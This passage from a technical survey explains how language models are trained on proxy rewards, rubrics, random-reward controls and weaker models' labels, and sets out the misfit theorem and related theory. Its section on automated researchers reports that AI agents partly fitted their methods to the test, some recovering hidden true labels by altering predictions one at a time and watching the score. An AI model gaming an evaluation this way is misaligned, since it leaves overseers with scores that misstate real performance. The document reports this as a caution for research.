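A more ambitious approach is to train on one subject and hope for improvement in others. Mathematics is a popular choice because a program can compare a final answer with the correct one. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The other learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The table gives average scores on three groups of four tests each.

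| Tests | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and code | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 in place of 51.0, but its four individual scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning and imitation produced similar gains in mathematics but very different results on the tasks least like mathematics. Imitation more than halved the average score on those tasks, so a developer who looked only at mathematics would have missed most of the damage. Huan and colleagues also found, among more than 20 publicly available models, that those trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over to other tasks more consistently than those trained by imitation, although these models also differed in other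 ways.

The improvement was narrower than the averages suggest. One planning test accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the score on that test from 10.7 to 65.4, and imitation raised it to 68.6. Such a large jump under both methods may mean that the base model could already do much of the task but did not give its answers in the expected form. On the instruction-following test, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 69.2 to 70.0.

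All twelve tests also have answers that a program can check, so the experiment shows transfer from mathematics to other checkable work. Finding out whether it extends to advice or essays would require people to judge the results.

### Turning a judgement into a checklist

Developers can also make part of the target itself checkable. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use such lists as the reward for reinforcement learning. With weights w_j that add up to 1, the reward for answer y to prompt x can be written as

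r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y)

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. A mathematics problem with a known answer is the special case of a single criterion with a weight of 1.

Suppose a patient asks about daily morning headaches, and the rubric gives 0.4 for recommending a blood test, 0.3 for explaining when to seek urgent help and 0.3 for plain language. An answer that recommends the test in technical language, without explaining when to seek urgent help, scores 0.4. An answer that recommends only painkillers, but explains in plain language when to seek urgent help, scores 0.6. Doctors might well prefer the first answer. Each criterion is sensible, but the two less important ones together outweigh the most important one.

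A rubric also cannot reward or penalise what its writer left out. An answer could meet all three criteria and still suggest a drug that is dangerous for this patient. The cleaning robot whose reward omitted a room had the same problem. The problem is worse when the writer lacks the expertise to know what matters. Some qualities, such as an argument's coherence, depend on the whole answer and are hard to divide into separate criteria.

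A program can check some rubric criteria, such as word count, but judging whether an explanation is clear usually requires a person or another language model. A rubric graded by a model is therefore still a kind of reward model, though one that is easier to inspect, because a doctor, for example, can check whether the grader judged a single criterion correctly.

Rubrics can also improve training where correct answers exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes work that penalises unsound steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of the final answer would miss. In another study it covers, rewarding correct answers to closed questions and using rubrics for open ones worked better than either reward alone. A developer with both kinds of task therefore has some reason to train on both, instead of relying on training in mathematics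 to improve answers to open questions.

### Random rewards as a control

A gain after training does not prove that the model learned from the reward. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A developer who tested only correct rewards might have credited them with the whole gain, but random rewards achieved 74% of it. Other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse with random rewards. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

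A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct. On average, it should raise the probability of each answer as often as it lowers it, so the improvement must come from somewhere else, though researchers disagree about where.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. In their account, clipping favours what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which works well for it, and training made it do so more often.

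Others suspect that the model had seen the test problems in training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a benchmark that did not overlap with the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random and incorrect rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

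A third group argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and also reports improvements in other model families. *Checking the Checkers* attributes these improvements to the strength of the model, but considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to the format of the prompt, and that one of the disputed experiments left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. If the untrained model scores badly because of the prompt, a model that has only learned the format can appear to have improved at mathematics.

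Whichever explanation is right, a developer who wants to know what a checkable task contributed needs some comparisons:

- Test the untrained model with several prompt formats, and use the best result as the baseline.
- Repeat the training with random rewards, keeping everything else the same. Use several random seeds, because the results can vary.
- Measure every run on the target as well as on the checkable task, with questions written after the model's pretraining ended.
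- Try a second model family before concluding that the method works in general.

If random rewards improve performance on the target as much as correct ones do, the training is eliciting an ability the model already had. The improvement may still be useful, but a more accurate checker is unlikely to add much. Huan and colleagues' model also belongs to the Qwen family, so repeating the training with random rewards would help show how much of its improvement outside mathematics depended on rewarding correct answers.

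### What predicts transfer

Shared skills matter, but they are hard to identify in advance. Pruksachatkun and colleagues gave their models 25 further tests of narrow language skills. Performance on the target tasks correlated more strongly with skills involving meaning, such as working out which words refer to the same person, than with surface skills such as estimating the length of a sentence. However, some of the strongest correlations were with tests that resembled the model's original pretraining. Those correlations came almost entirely from harmful intermediate tasks, which seemed to make the model forget what it had known. A proxy task can therefore fail because it makes the model forget, even if it also teaches something useful. Phang and colleagues recommend trying several closely related tasks and choosing by results on the target, which requires at least a small gold measure.

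The benefit also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took copies of a model saved at different points in training and trained them further, using correct rewards in some runs and random rewards in others. The earliest copies barely improved with either. Later copies improved with correct rewards but only weakly with random ones. Copies from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, sometimes reached high accuracy even with random rewards. Training on a checkable task is therefore unlikely to help a model that lacks the basic knowledge the task requires.

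The intermediate copies complicate the use of random rewards as a control. The study suggests that these copies had the relevant knowledge but could not yet use it readily, so they needed correct rewards to bring it out. Even if correct rewards work and random ones do not, then, the training may be eliciting an existing ability instead of teaching a new one.

The training method can determine whether a model keeps its other abilities. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model less than imitation did, as measured by KL divergence from its starting point, on both mathematical and unrelated tasks. This is consistent with its better results on other tasks. But the training data differed as well as the algorithm, because reinforcement learning used answers that the model wrote itself, while imitation used text from a larger model.

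The source of the text may explain part of the difference. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the solutions supplied with a set of competition problems, accuracy fell well below its level before fine-tuning. They therefore replaced many of the solutions with correct ones sampled from a model of the same family. A developer who has to use imitation could go further and train the model on its own successes, the method Russo analysed. Comparing that model with one trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems would show how much the algorithm contributes.

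## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

A weak supervisor's labels are for the task the developer cares about, unlike scores on a checkable task, but some of them are wrong. The developer trains a strong student model on these labels. The proxy objective is to match the labels, and the target is to give correct answers. A student that matched every label would be only as good as its supervisor, so the method succeeds only if the student departs from the labels where they are wrong.

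### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They followed the same steps for each task:

1. Fine-tune a small model on half of the data, using the true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half. For yes-or-no questions, its labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a statement is true.
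3. Fine-tune a large model on these labels without showing it the true ones. This is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling.
5. Test all three on new examples with true labels, and calculate how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student recovered.

The tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best next move, and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

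| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | A chain of intermediate models |
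| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added 10 to 20 points |

Each model in the chain labels fresh puzzles for a slightly larger one. This suited chess because plain fine-tuning worked well there when the two models were close in size, but badly when the gap was large. The chain helped only slightly on language questions and not at all in reward modelling.

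Plain fine-tuning penalises the student for every disagreement with the supervisor, even when the student is right. The confidence loss lets the student keep some of its disagreements:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE is the cross-entropy, and the student's own verdict is its prediction rounded to yes or no. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 30%. With α = 0.75, the loss is lowest at 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100% = 82.5%, so the student's answer stays yes. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so that the student had some time to learn the task from the supervisor before training relied on the student's own verdicts.

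The cut-off for rounding moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as true. This uses the fact that true and false examples were about equally common in these datasets, and it is practical only for tasks with few possible answers. The loss made results slightly worse for smaller students. It also reinforces the student's confident answers, including the wrong ones.

Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling was so much harder, but their experiments give some hints. Stopping training at the best moment, which they could find only by looking at the true labels, added about 5 points, so learning the supervisor's mistakes late in training explains only a small part of the difficulty. Extra training on conversations helped more, and the two together recovered 30% to 40% of the gap. The extra training used both the good and the bad answers and ignored which ones people had preferred,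 so it could not teach the preferences directly. Perhaps the base model did not readily represent what makes one chat answer better than another until it had seen more of them. On many of the language tasks, by contrast, the largest models did about as well from five examples in the prompt as from fine-tuning, so the relevant knowledge was easy to bring out.

These figures measure only how accurately the student predicts preferences. Burns and colleagues did not train a language model against the resulting reward model, so the experiments do not show whether the reward model would remain accurate under optimisation.

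### How far the analogy with people holds

The researchers' main reservation is that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's errors. Models learn from human text, so a very capable one will probably be good at predicting what a person would say, including the mistakes. The student models in the experiments had not been trained to predict small models in this way. Larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

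Burns and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the student can imitate its supervisor's errors. In one experiment on science questions, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce any mistake the classifier made. The student was barely more accurate than the classifier. The researchers then replaced the classifier's labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to make them equally inaccurate. The student became much more accurate than these labels because their errors had no pattern for it to learn.

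A more extreme test revealed the weak label in every prompt by adding text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average recovered gap fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. A student that can easily predict its supervisor's labels may therefore learn almost nothing else, and the confidence loss does little to prevent this.

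"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also raises the concern that the students had seen human answers to similar tasks during pretraining. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to draw out. An experiment with images avoids this problem because the student had learned its features from images without labels. Its supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels, so the weak labels recovered 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the fully trained student.

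### Which supervisor to use

If the pattern of errors matters this much, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for squared error and a simple kind of linear student. They divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot:

supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

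student's error = representable part + A

where A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. Suppose A is 1. Supervisor X has an error of 5, of which the student can represent only 1, while supervisor Y has an error of 3, all of it representable. A student trained on X's labels has an error of 2, and one trained on Y's has an error of 4. The less accurate supervisor is the better choice, and Y's student is worse than Y itself. In Li and Cai's own example, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on which part of their error it can represent.

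A student can easily learn a supervisor's consistent error, such as always misjudging questions about one drug, but it will mostly average away errors on questions with no common feature. This fits the result with randomly flipped labels. When A is zero, the student's improvement equals its misfit, which is the part of the labels it failed to reproduce.

The same reasoning applies when developers combine several supervisors. They often give more weight to supervisors that are more accurate or that agree with the others. Li and Cai prove that weighting supervisors based on their own errors can make the student's avoidable error arbitrarily many times larger than it would be under the best weighting.

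A developer cannot discover the right weights by collecting more unlabelled data. Li and Cai construct two possible truths under which each of two supervisors gives the same labels, so the students trained on those labels are also the same, and the developer cannot observe which truth holds. Under the first truth, the first supervisor has an error of 3.25 and its student does worse, with an error of 4.25. Under the second, the same supervisor has an error of 11.25 and its student does better, with an error of 8.25. The best mixture is five parts of the first supervisor's labels to three of the second's under the first truth, and three parts to five under the second.

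The developer therefore needs some true labels, but perhaps not many. Choosing the best mixture of m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. In this linear setting, training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as mixing the predictions of separately trained students, so the developer can evaluate every mixture by training just one student per supervisor.

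Fine-tuning a language model is not linear, so none of these guarantees applies directly. A developer can still reasonably train a student on each candidate supervisor's labels, with the same settings, and compare the students instead of the supervisors. If each answer is either right or wrong, the developer needs true labels only for the test examples on which the students disagree, because the students all score the same on the rest.

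### Which labels to keep

A developer with one supervisor can still choose which of its labels to train on. Burns and colleagues had little success choosing by confidence. They trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped helping when around 70% to 80% were.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, report much better results for human preferences. They fine-tuned a small model, with either 125 million or 500 million parameters, on human comparisons for 30% of a dataset. It then scored both answers in each remaining pair, and they trained a larger model on its choices with direct preference optimisation. Each pair counted in proportion to

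confidence = 2 · (σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer) − 0.5)

where σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the scores are equal, the pair counts for nothing. A difference of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91.

On a widely used set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the resulting model outperformed one trained on human labels for the whole dataset, even when the small model had learned from only 20% of the human labels. Discarding the less confident labels also worked, and on the helpfulness data, keeping only the most confident 30% produced the best result by a clear margin.

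It is surprising that a small model trained to imitate people should provide better labels than they do. This may be because people choose inconsistently when two answers are close, and the weighting removes most of the close cases. The evaluation also gives reason for caution. A reward model scored the answers, and the results show how often the final model's answer outscored that of the same model before preference training. Models that learned from weak labels had also been fine-tuned earlier on answers the weak model preferred, so they may have had a lower baseline to beat. Each result comes from a single run.

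Afzali and colleagues' results may be consistent with those of Burns and colleagues. Confidence may help more with preferences because preference labels are often unreliable, and Burns and colleagues also found that it helped when labels were unreliable. But the studies also differ in their models, training methods and measures of success, which could also explain the results, and no experiment has tested which explanation is right.

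Confidence is also no use when the supervisor is confidently wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes learning when to trust a weak teacher, warns that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilise the student when the data differ from those the teacher learned from. Other methods therefore use more than the supervisor's confidence. For example, *DC-W2S* (2026), which trains models to judge steps of biological reasoning, selects labels partly by where the examples lie relative to the boundary between right and wrong.

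### Answers or comparisons

Weak models can also supply answers for a student to learn from, but a student that imitates answers worse than its own usually gets worse. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the student can still learn from the difference between a weak answer and an even weaker one.

They took a public set of comparisons and removed every answer written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, or stronger. They then took that model and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, and trained one copy of each to imitate the better answer in every pair and another to prefer the better answer to the worse one. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks.

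| Student | Before training | Imitating the better answers | Learning from the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The better answers were the same under both methods, so the gain came from the contrast. Suppose a model judges answers by two features, sound reasoning (which it should value) and a misleading cue (which it should ignore). A student gives them weights of 4 and 1, a weak teacher gives them 2 and 2, and a weaker teacher 1 and 2. Imitating the weak teacher moves the student towards 2 and 2, which is worse. But the difference between the teachers is 1 and 0, because their shared mistake cancels out, and adding it to the student gives 5 and 1. If the weak teacher relied on the cue more than the weaker one did, the student would learn to rely on it more too. Geng and colleagues prove for a simple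 classifier that the difference can point in a helpful direction with high probability, even when either teacher alone would mislead the student. Liu and colleagues' method for tuning a large model by proxy also uses a difference between two small models, but applies it to the large model's predictions.

Two controlled experiments support the hypothesis. In one, quality was the number of bold section headings. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the number to 81.1, and reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the number hardly changed.

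The other experiment trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model from the same family. This raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas training it to imitate its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The score rose with the first method even though none of the preferred answers was better than what the model could already produce.

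The figure of 81.1 also shows that training on comparisons needs a limit on optimisation, as training on a reward model does. A comparison gives the student a direction to move in but not a distance, so the model kept adding headings until almost every word had one.

Geng and colleagues then tried the method at a realistic scale on Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models, including some with over 70 billion parameters, and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues started from the same partly trained model and used the same prompts, but labelled every answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as preferred and every answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected, without checking which was better. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average over 11 benchmarks, and generating the answers took about 6%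 of the computation.

They found that the preferred answers must not be much worse than the student's own. Above that level, the size of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers mattered most. A developer whose supervisors are all weak could therefore gain more by ranking them than by training the student to imitate the best one's answers. But the ranking has to be right on average, and model size is a less obvious guide to quality on tasks where no one has tested the models.

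### Methods found by AI agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes Anthropic's search with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in more detail. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The search took five days and cost about $18,000. The agents achieved a result of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for humans. The human result came from two researchers who spent seven days tuning four published methods, so it measures how well existing methods perform, not what people could have invented.

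Several of the agents' methods use the student's internal representations of the examples to decide which weak labels to rely on. One looks for a direction in the student's activations that separates the two classes, without using any labels, and gives more weight to weak labels that agree with it. Combined with further steps, it recovered 0.93 of the gap. Another keeps the half of the weak labels that best fit the student's representations, for instance because similar examples have the same label, and recovered 0.75. A method that relied mainly on the supervisor's confidence recovered 0.68. It trained the student on the half of the labels with the highest confidence, then on all of them.

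The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some discovered true labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Results on new data are therefore more informative than these scores. The method that did best on the chat data also worked on mathematics and code after the researchers adjusted its settings. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

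The same dependence explains the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4. The method that Wen and colleagues chose had recovered 0.78 of the gap between the small models. It treats the untrained student's opinion as a starting probability and corrects it using the weak label, according to how reliable the supervisor seems to be on such examples. Suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, and a supervisor that is right 60% of the time chooses B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

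(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

so the method overrules the supervisor. If the student had given A only 52%, the result would be 42% and the weak label would stand. On Anthropic's production data, the untrained model's preferences were too faint to correct many labels. The final improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's opinion badly because they asked only for a single-letter choice. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences. A later paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery. The best methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging for automated research in general, but the methods address specific faults, not the problem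 of learning from a weaker model's labels.

### How training on weak labels fails

If a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, it must have copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of test examples and the student agrees with it on 85%. The two can agree on correct labels in at most 70% of examples, so they must agree on wrong labels in at least 15%, which is half of the supervisor's 30% error rate. Burns and colleagues found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy in many of their experiments. A developer can make the same comparison by estimating the supervisor's accuracy from a small sample of true labels.

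The student often starts copying the weak model during training. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy rose and then fell, sometimes before it had seen all the data once. Agreement with the weak labels does not show when this decline begins. On language questions, stopping at the highest true accuracy recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap than using held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. When the gap was large, the difference was about 15 points with plain fine-tuning and 5 with the confidence loss.

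Training can also make a student worse even if it still outperforms its supervisor. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning. To detect this, researchers have to test the student before fine-tuning too.

A student may succeed on data like its training data and fail elsewhere. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on weak labels from one preference dataset, tested them on other datasets of the same broad kind, such as helpfulness, and compared the student with its supervisor on each dataset. One method, in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak model makes the final choice, produced a student that beat its supervisor by 10.0 and 6.3 points on two new datasets but trailed it by 15.7 points on the original. Le and colleagues subtract any loss on the original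 dataset from the gain on the new one. By that measure, both transfers failed, scoring −5.7 and −9.4.

Their remedy penalises the student when its internal representation of the answers moves far from that of a copy of the model frozen before training. For students trained on one helpfulness dataset, it raised the gain on another from 0.6 to 4.4 points. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. It did not always work. One student beat its supervisor by 0.3 points on the original dataset and 4.7 on a new one, but did 2.6 points worse on a third. Burns and colleagues had tried several ways of limiting how much fine-tuning changes the student and found no benefit, but they mostly tested on data like the training data, where such limits matter less.

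Reinforcement learning on weak rewards shows signs of trouble when the training reward quickly levels off while performance on other tests stays flat. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that models in this state reach correct answers through reasoning that does not support those answers. Their outputs remain varied, so measuring output diversity, the usual check on exploration, does not reveal the problem. Longer training is unlikely to help. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning restored the gains, and further pretraining on text rich in reasoning increased the benefit.

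## Why a student can exceed the labels it was trained on

A student can improve on its supervisor only where its answers differ from the weak labels. The reason it failed to fit those labels determines whether the differences are corrections or new mistakes.

### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least its *misfit*, which is how much it still disagrees with the weak labels. Let D be the average squared difference between two sets of answers. Then

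D(student, truth) ≤ D(supervisor, truth) − D(student, supervisor)

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The theorem assumes that training finds the function closest to the weak labels among those available to the student. It also assumes that the available functions include the true function and form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also available. The supervisor can be any function. Fine-tuning only the last linear layer of a network meets the convexity condition.

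The four-step proof uses s for the student's answers, w for the supervisor's answers, t for the truth and E for an average over examples.

1. Since t − w = (t − s) + (s − w), squaring and averaging gives D(w, t) = D(s, t) + D(s, w) + 2E[(t − s)(s − w)]. The theorem follows if the last term is not negative.
2. Consider the function s + λ(t − s), which lies a fraction λ of the way from the student to the truth. It is available to the student because the set is convex.
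3. Its distance from the weak labels is D(s, w) + 2λE[(t − s)(s − w)] + λ²D(s, t). This cannot be less than D(s, w), because s is the closest available function.
4. Subtracting D(s, w) and dividing by λ gives 2E[(t − s)(s − w)] + λD(s, t) ≥ 0. This holds however small λ is, so E[(t − s)(s − w)] cannot be negative.

For example, suppose a supervisor rates the urgency of a medical complaint at 0.9 when patients phrase it one way and 0.3 when they phrase it another. The phrasings are equally common, and the right rating for both is 0.5. The student's representation does not distinguish them, so the student has to give both the same rating, and the closest fit is 0.6. The supervisor's error is (0.4² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.10, the misfit is 0.3² = 0.09, and the student's error is 0.1² = 0.01. The student could not learn the difference between the two ratings, which was entirely error, but it learned the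 supervisor's tendency to rate the complaint too high.

The gain equals the misfit exactly here, as it does whenever the student can use any linear function of its features and the true function is one of them. In that case λ can also be negative, so the last term in step 1 must be zero. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain matched the misfit almost exactly.

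### What happens without each assumption

A developer can measure the misfit without any true labels, but can't tell from the weak labels whether the student can represent the truth. Suppose the two phrasings describe different complaints, with correct ratings of 0.8 and 0.4. The student still answers 0.6 to both, and the misfit is still 0.09. But the student is now worse than its supervisor, with an error of 0.04 compared with 0.01.

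If the best function available to the student has a small error ε, the bound on the student's error rises by an amount proportional to √ε. Even a small ε can matter, since √0.01 is 0.1. Training on a finite number of weak labels adds terms that shrink with the fourth root of that number, so halving those terms takes 16 times as many labels.

Without convexity, the theorem's bound can fail badly. Suppose the right answer to a question is 0, the supervisor answers 0.6, and the student can answer only 0 or 1. The student picks 1, which is closer to 0.6. The supervisor's error is 0.36 and the misfit is 0.16, so the theorem would limit the student's error to 0.20, but the student's error is 1. The set of functions a neural network can learn through full fine-tuning is not generally convex either, because one network usually cannot reproduce the average of two networks' outputs.

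The student must also have fitted the labels as closely as it can. An untrained student may disagree with its supervisor about almost everything, but that disagreement is not evidence of knowledge.

The restriction to squared loss is easier to relax. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to every loss that is a *Bregman divergence*. For a smooth, strictly convex function ψ, this is the height of ψ at x above the line that touches ψ at y:

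D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

Choosing ψ(x) = x² gives the squared difference, and another choice gives the KL divergence. For classification, with CE for cross-entropy, the result is

CE(truth, student) ≤ CE(truth, supervisor) − KL(student‖supervisor)

This requires training the student to minimise KL(student‖supervisor), whereas ordinary fine-tuning minimises KL(supervisor‖student). Suppose the student cannot distinguish two examples to which the supervisor gives probabilities of 90% and 50%. Ordinary fine-tuning assigns both the average probability, 70%. The reversed version averages the log-odds instead and assigns both 75%. The theorem covers only the reversed version. Also, a lower cross-entropy does not guarantee more correct answers.

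Mulgund and Pabbaraju also weaken the convexity assumption for classification by training a weighted average of k models instead of a single model. This adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. In their experiments, k = 100 was enough for the misfit to predict the gain well.

### Errors the student has no time to learn

A student can also outperform its supervisor even when it is able to copy the supervisor perfectly. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a supervisor with a limited number of neurons and a student with infinitely many. Both networks have a fixed, random first layer. The supervisor is the best its size allows, so all its error comes from that limit. If the student trains indefinitely, it reproduces the supervisor exactly, so the misfit and the gain are both zero.

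The gain comes from stopping earlier, because the student learns some patterns in the labels much faster than others. By time t, it has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a pattern, where ψ depends on the pattern. At t = 5, it has learned 99% of a pattern with ψ = 1 but only 5% of one with ψ = 0.01. If the truth lies mostly in the fast patterns and the supervisor's errors mostly in the slow ones, a student stopped at t = 5 has learned most of the truth and few of the errors. By t = 500, it has also learned 99% of the slow pattern, and with it most of the errors.

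Suppose the truth consists of a single fast pattern of size 1, and the supervisor's error is 0.10. In this model, supervisors of that size reproduce 90% of the pattern on average. The missing 10% contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error. The other 0.09 of the error varies with the supervisor's random first layer and spreads over many patterns, so early stopping can remove most of it. But the student cannot learn the missing 10% from the supervisor's labels, so its error cannot fall below 0.01, the square of the supervisor's error.

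Oliveira and Paquette prove this lower limit for their formulas in general, and show that a well-chosen stopping time can reach the same order of magnitude when the truth is a single pattern. If the truth combines patterns that the student learns at different speeds, there may be no single stopping time that suits them all. Their results for the standard ReLU network rely on an unproven approximation that simulations support.

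The misfit theorem does not cover this student, because its training stops before it reaches the closest fit. An explicit penalty on large weights can have a similar effect. Moniri and Hassani, whose work Oliveira and Paquette discuss, show that a student in linear regression can outperform its supervisor just by using a better penalty.

### When more weak labels help and when they harm

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) remove all these advantages and still find a gain. In their first setup, the supervisor and student are linear models with the same p inputs and the same training rule, without early stopping or a penalty. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's answers to m new examples. If m is at least p, the student copies the supervisor exactly. If m is smaller, many sets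 of weights fit all the supervisor's answers, and the training rule picks the smallest.

The student keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the m directions spanned by its examples, and loses the rest, whether signal or error. If all inputs vary equally, it keeps the same share of signal and error on average, so there is no gain. If some inputs vary much more than others, it keeps more of the supervisor's weights in the directions that vary most, which helps if the supervisor's errors lie mostly in the directions that vary little.

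In simulations with 400 inputs and 200 noisy true labels, a student with one pattern of input variation began to outperform its supervisor at about 38 weak labels. Its advantage then shrank towards zero as the number of weak labels approached 400. With four times the noise variance, the student was better with one or two weak labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with 30 or more. The supervisor was so noisy that a student that had learned almost nothing did better than one that had learned a little.

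This student fits every training label, so a developer can see its disagreements with the supervisor only on new examples.

The second model gives the student more random features than the supervisor. Whichever is scarcer, the student's weak labels or its features, acts as the bottleneck that filters the supervisor's errors. Suppose there are 400 inputs, of which 20 carry signal, and the supervisor has 16 features and the student 320. The formulas then give these ranges:

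| Number of weak labels | Student compared with supervisor |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 45 | Worse |
| 45 to 143 | Better |
| 143 to 649 | Worse |
| More than 649 | Better |

Up to 320 labels, the number of labels limits how closely the student can copy the supervisor. The student needs enough labels to get the signal, but too many pass on too much of the supervisor's error. Above 320, the student's features prevent it from copying the supervisor however many labels it sees, so extra labels only make its estimates less noisy. If both the labels and the features outnumber the inputs, nothing is filtered out and the student copies the supervisor.

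These results help explain why accounts disagree about whether a student benefits from having more parameters than examples. Zeinalpour and Najafi say that Moniri and Hassani treat the information such a student loses as harmful. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's own model, whether the loss is harmful depends on whether it removes mostly signal or mostly error. The exact thresholds apply only to these linear models, but they also cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more labels from a weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage. A developer should therefore try several quantities of weak labels and compare the results on the target, instead of assuming the largest set is best.

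### What pretraining contributes

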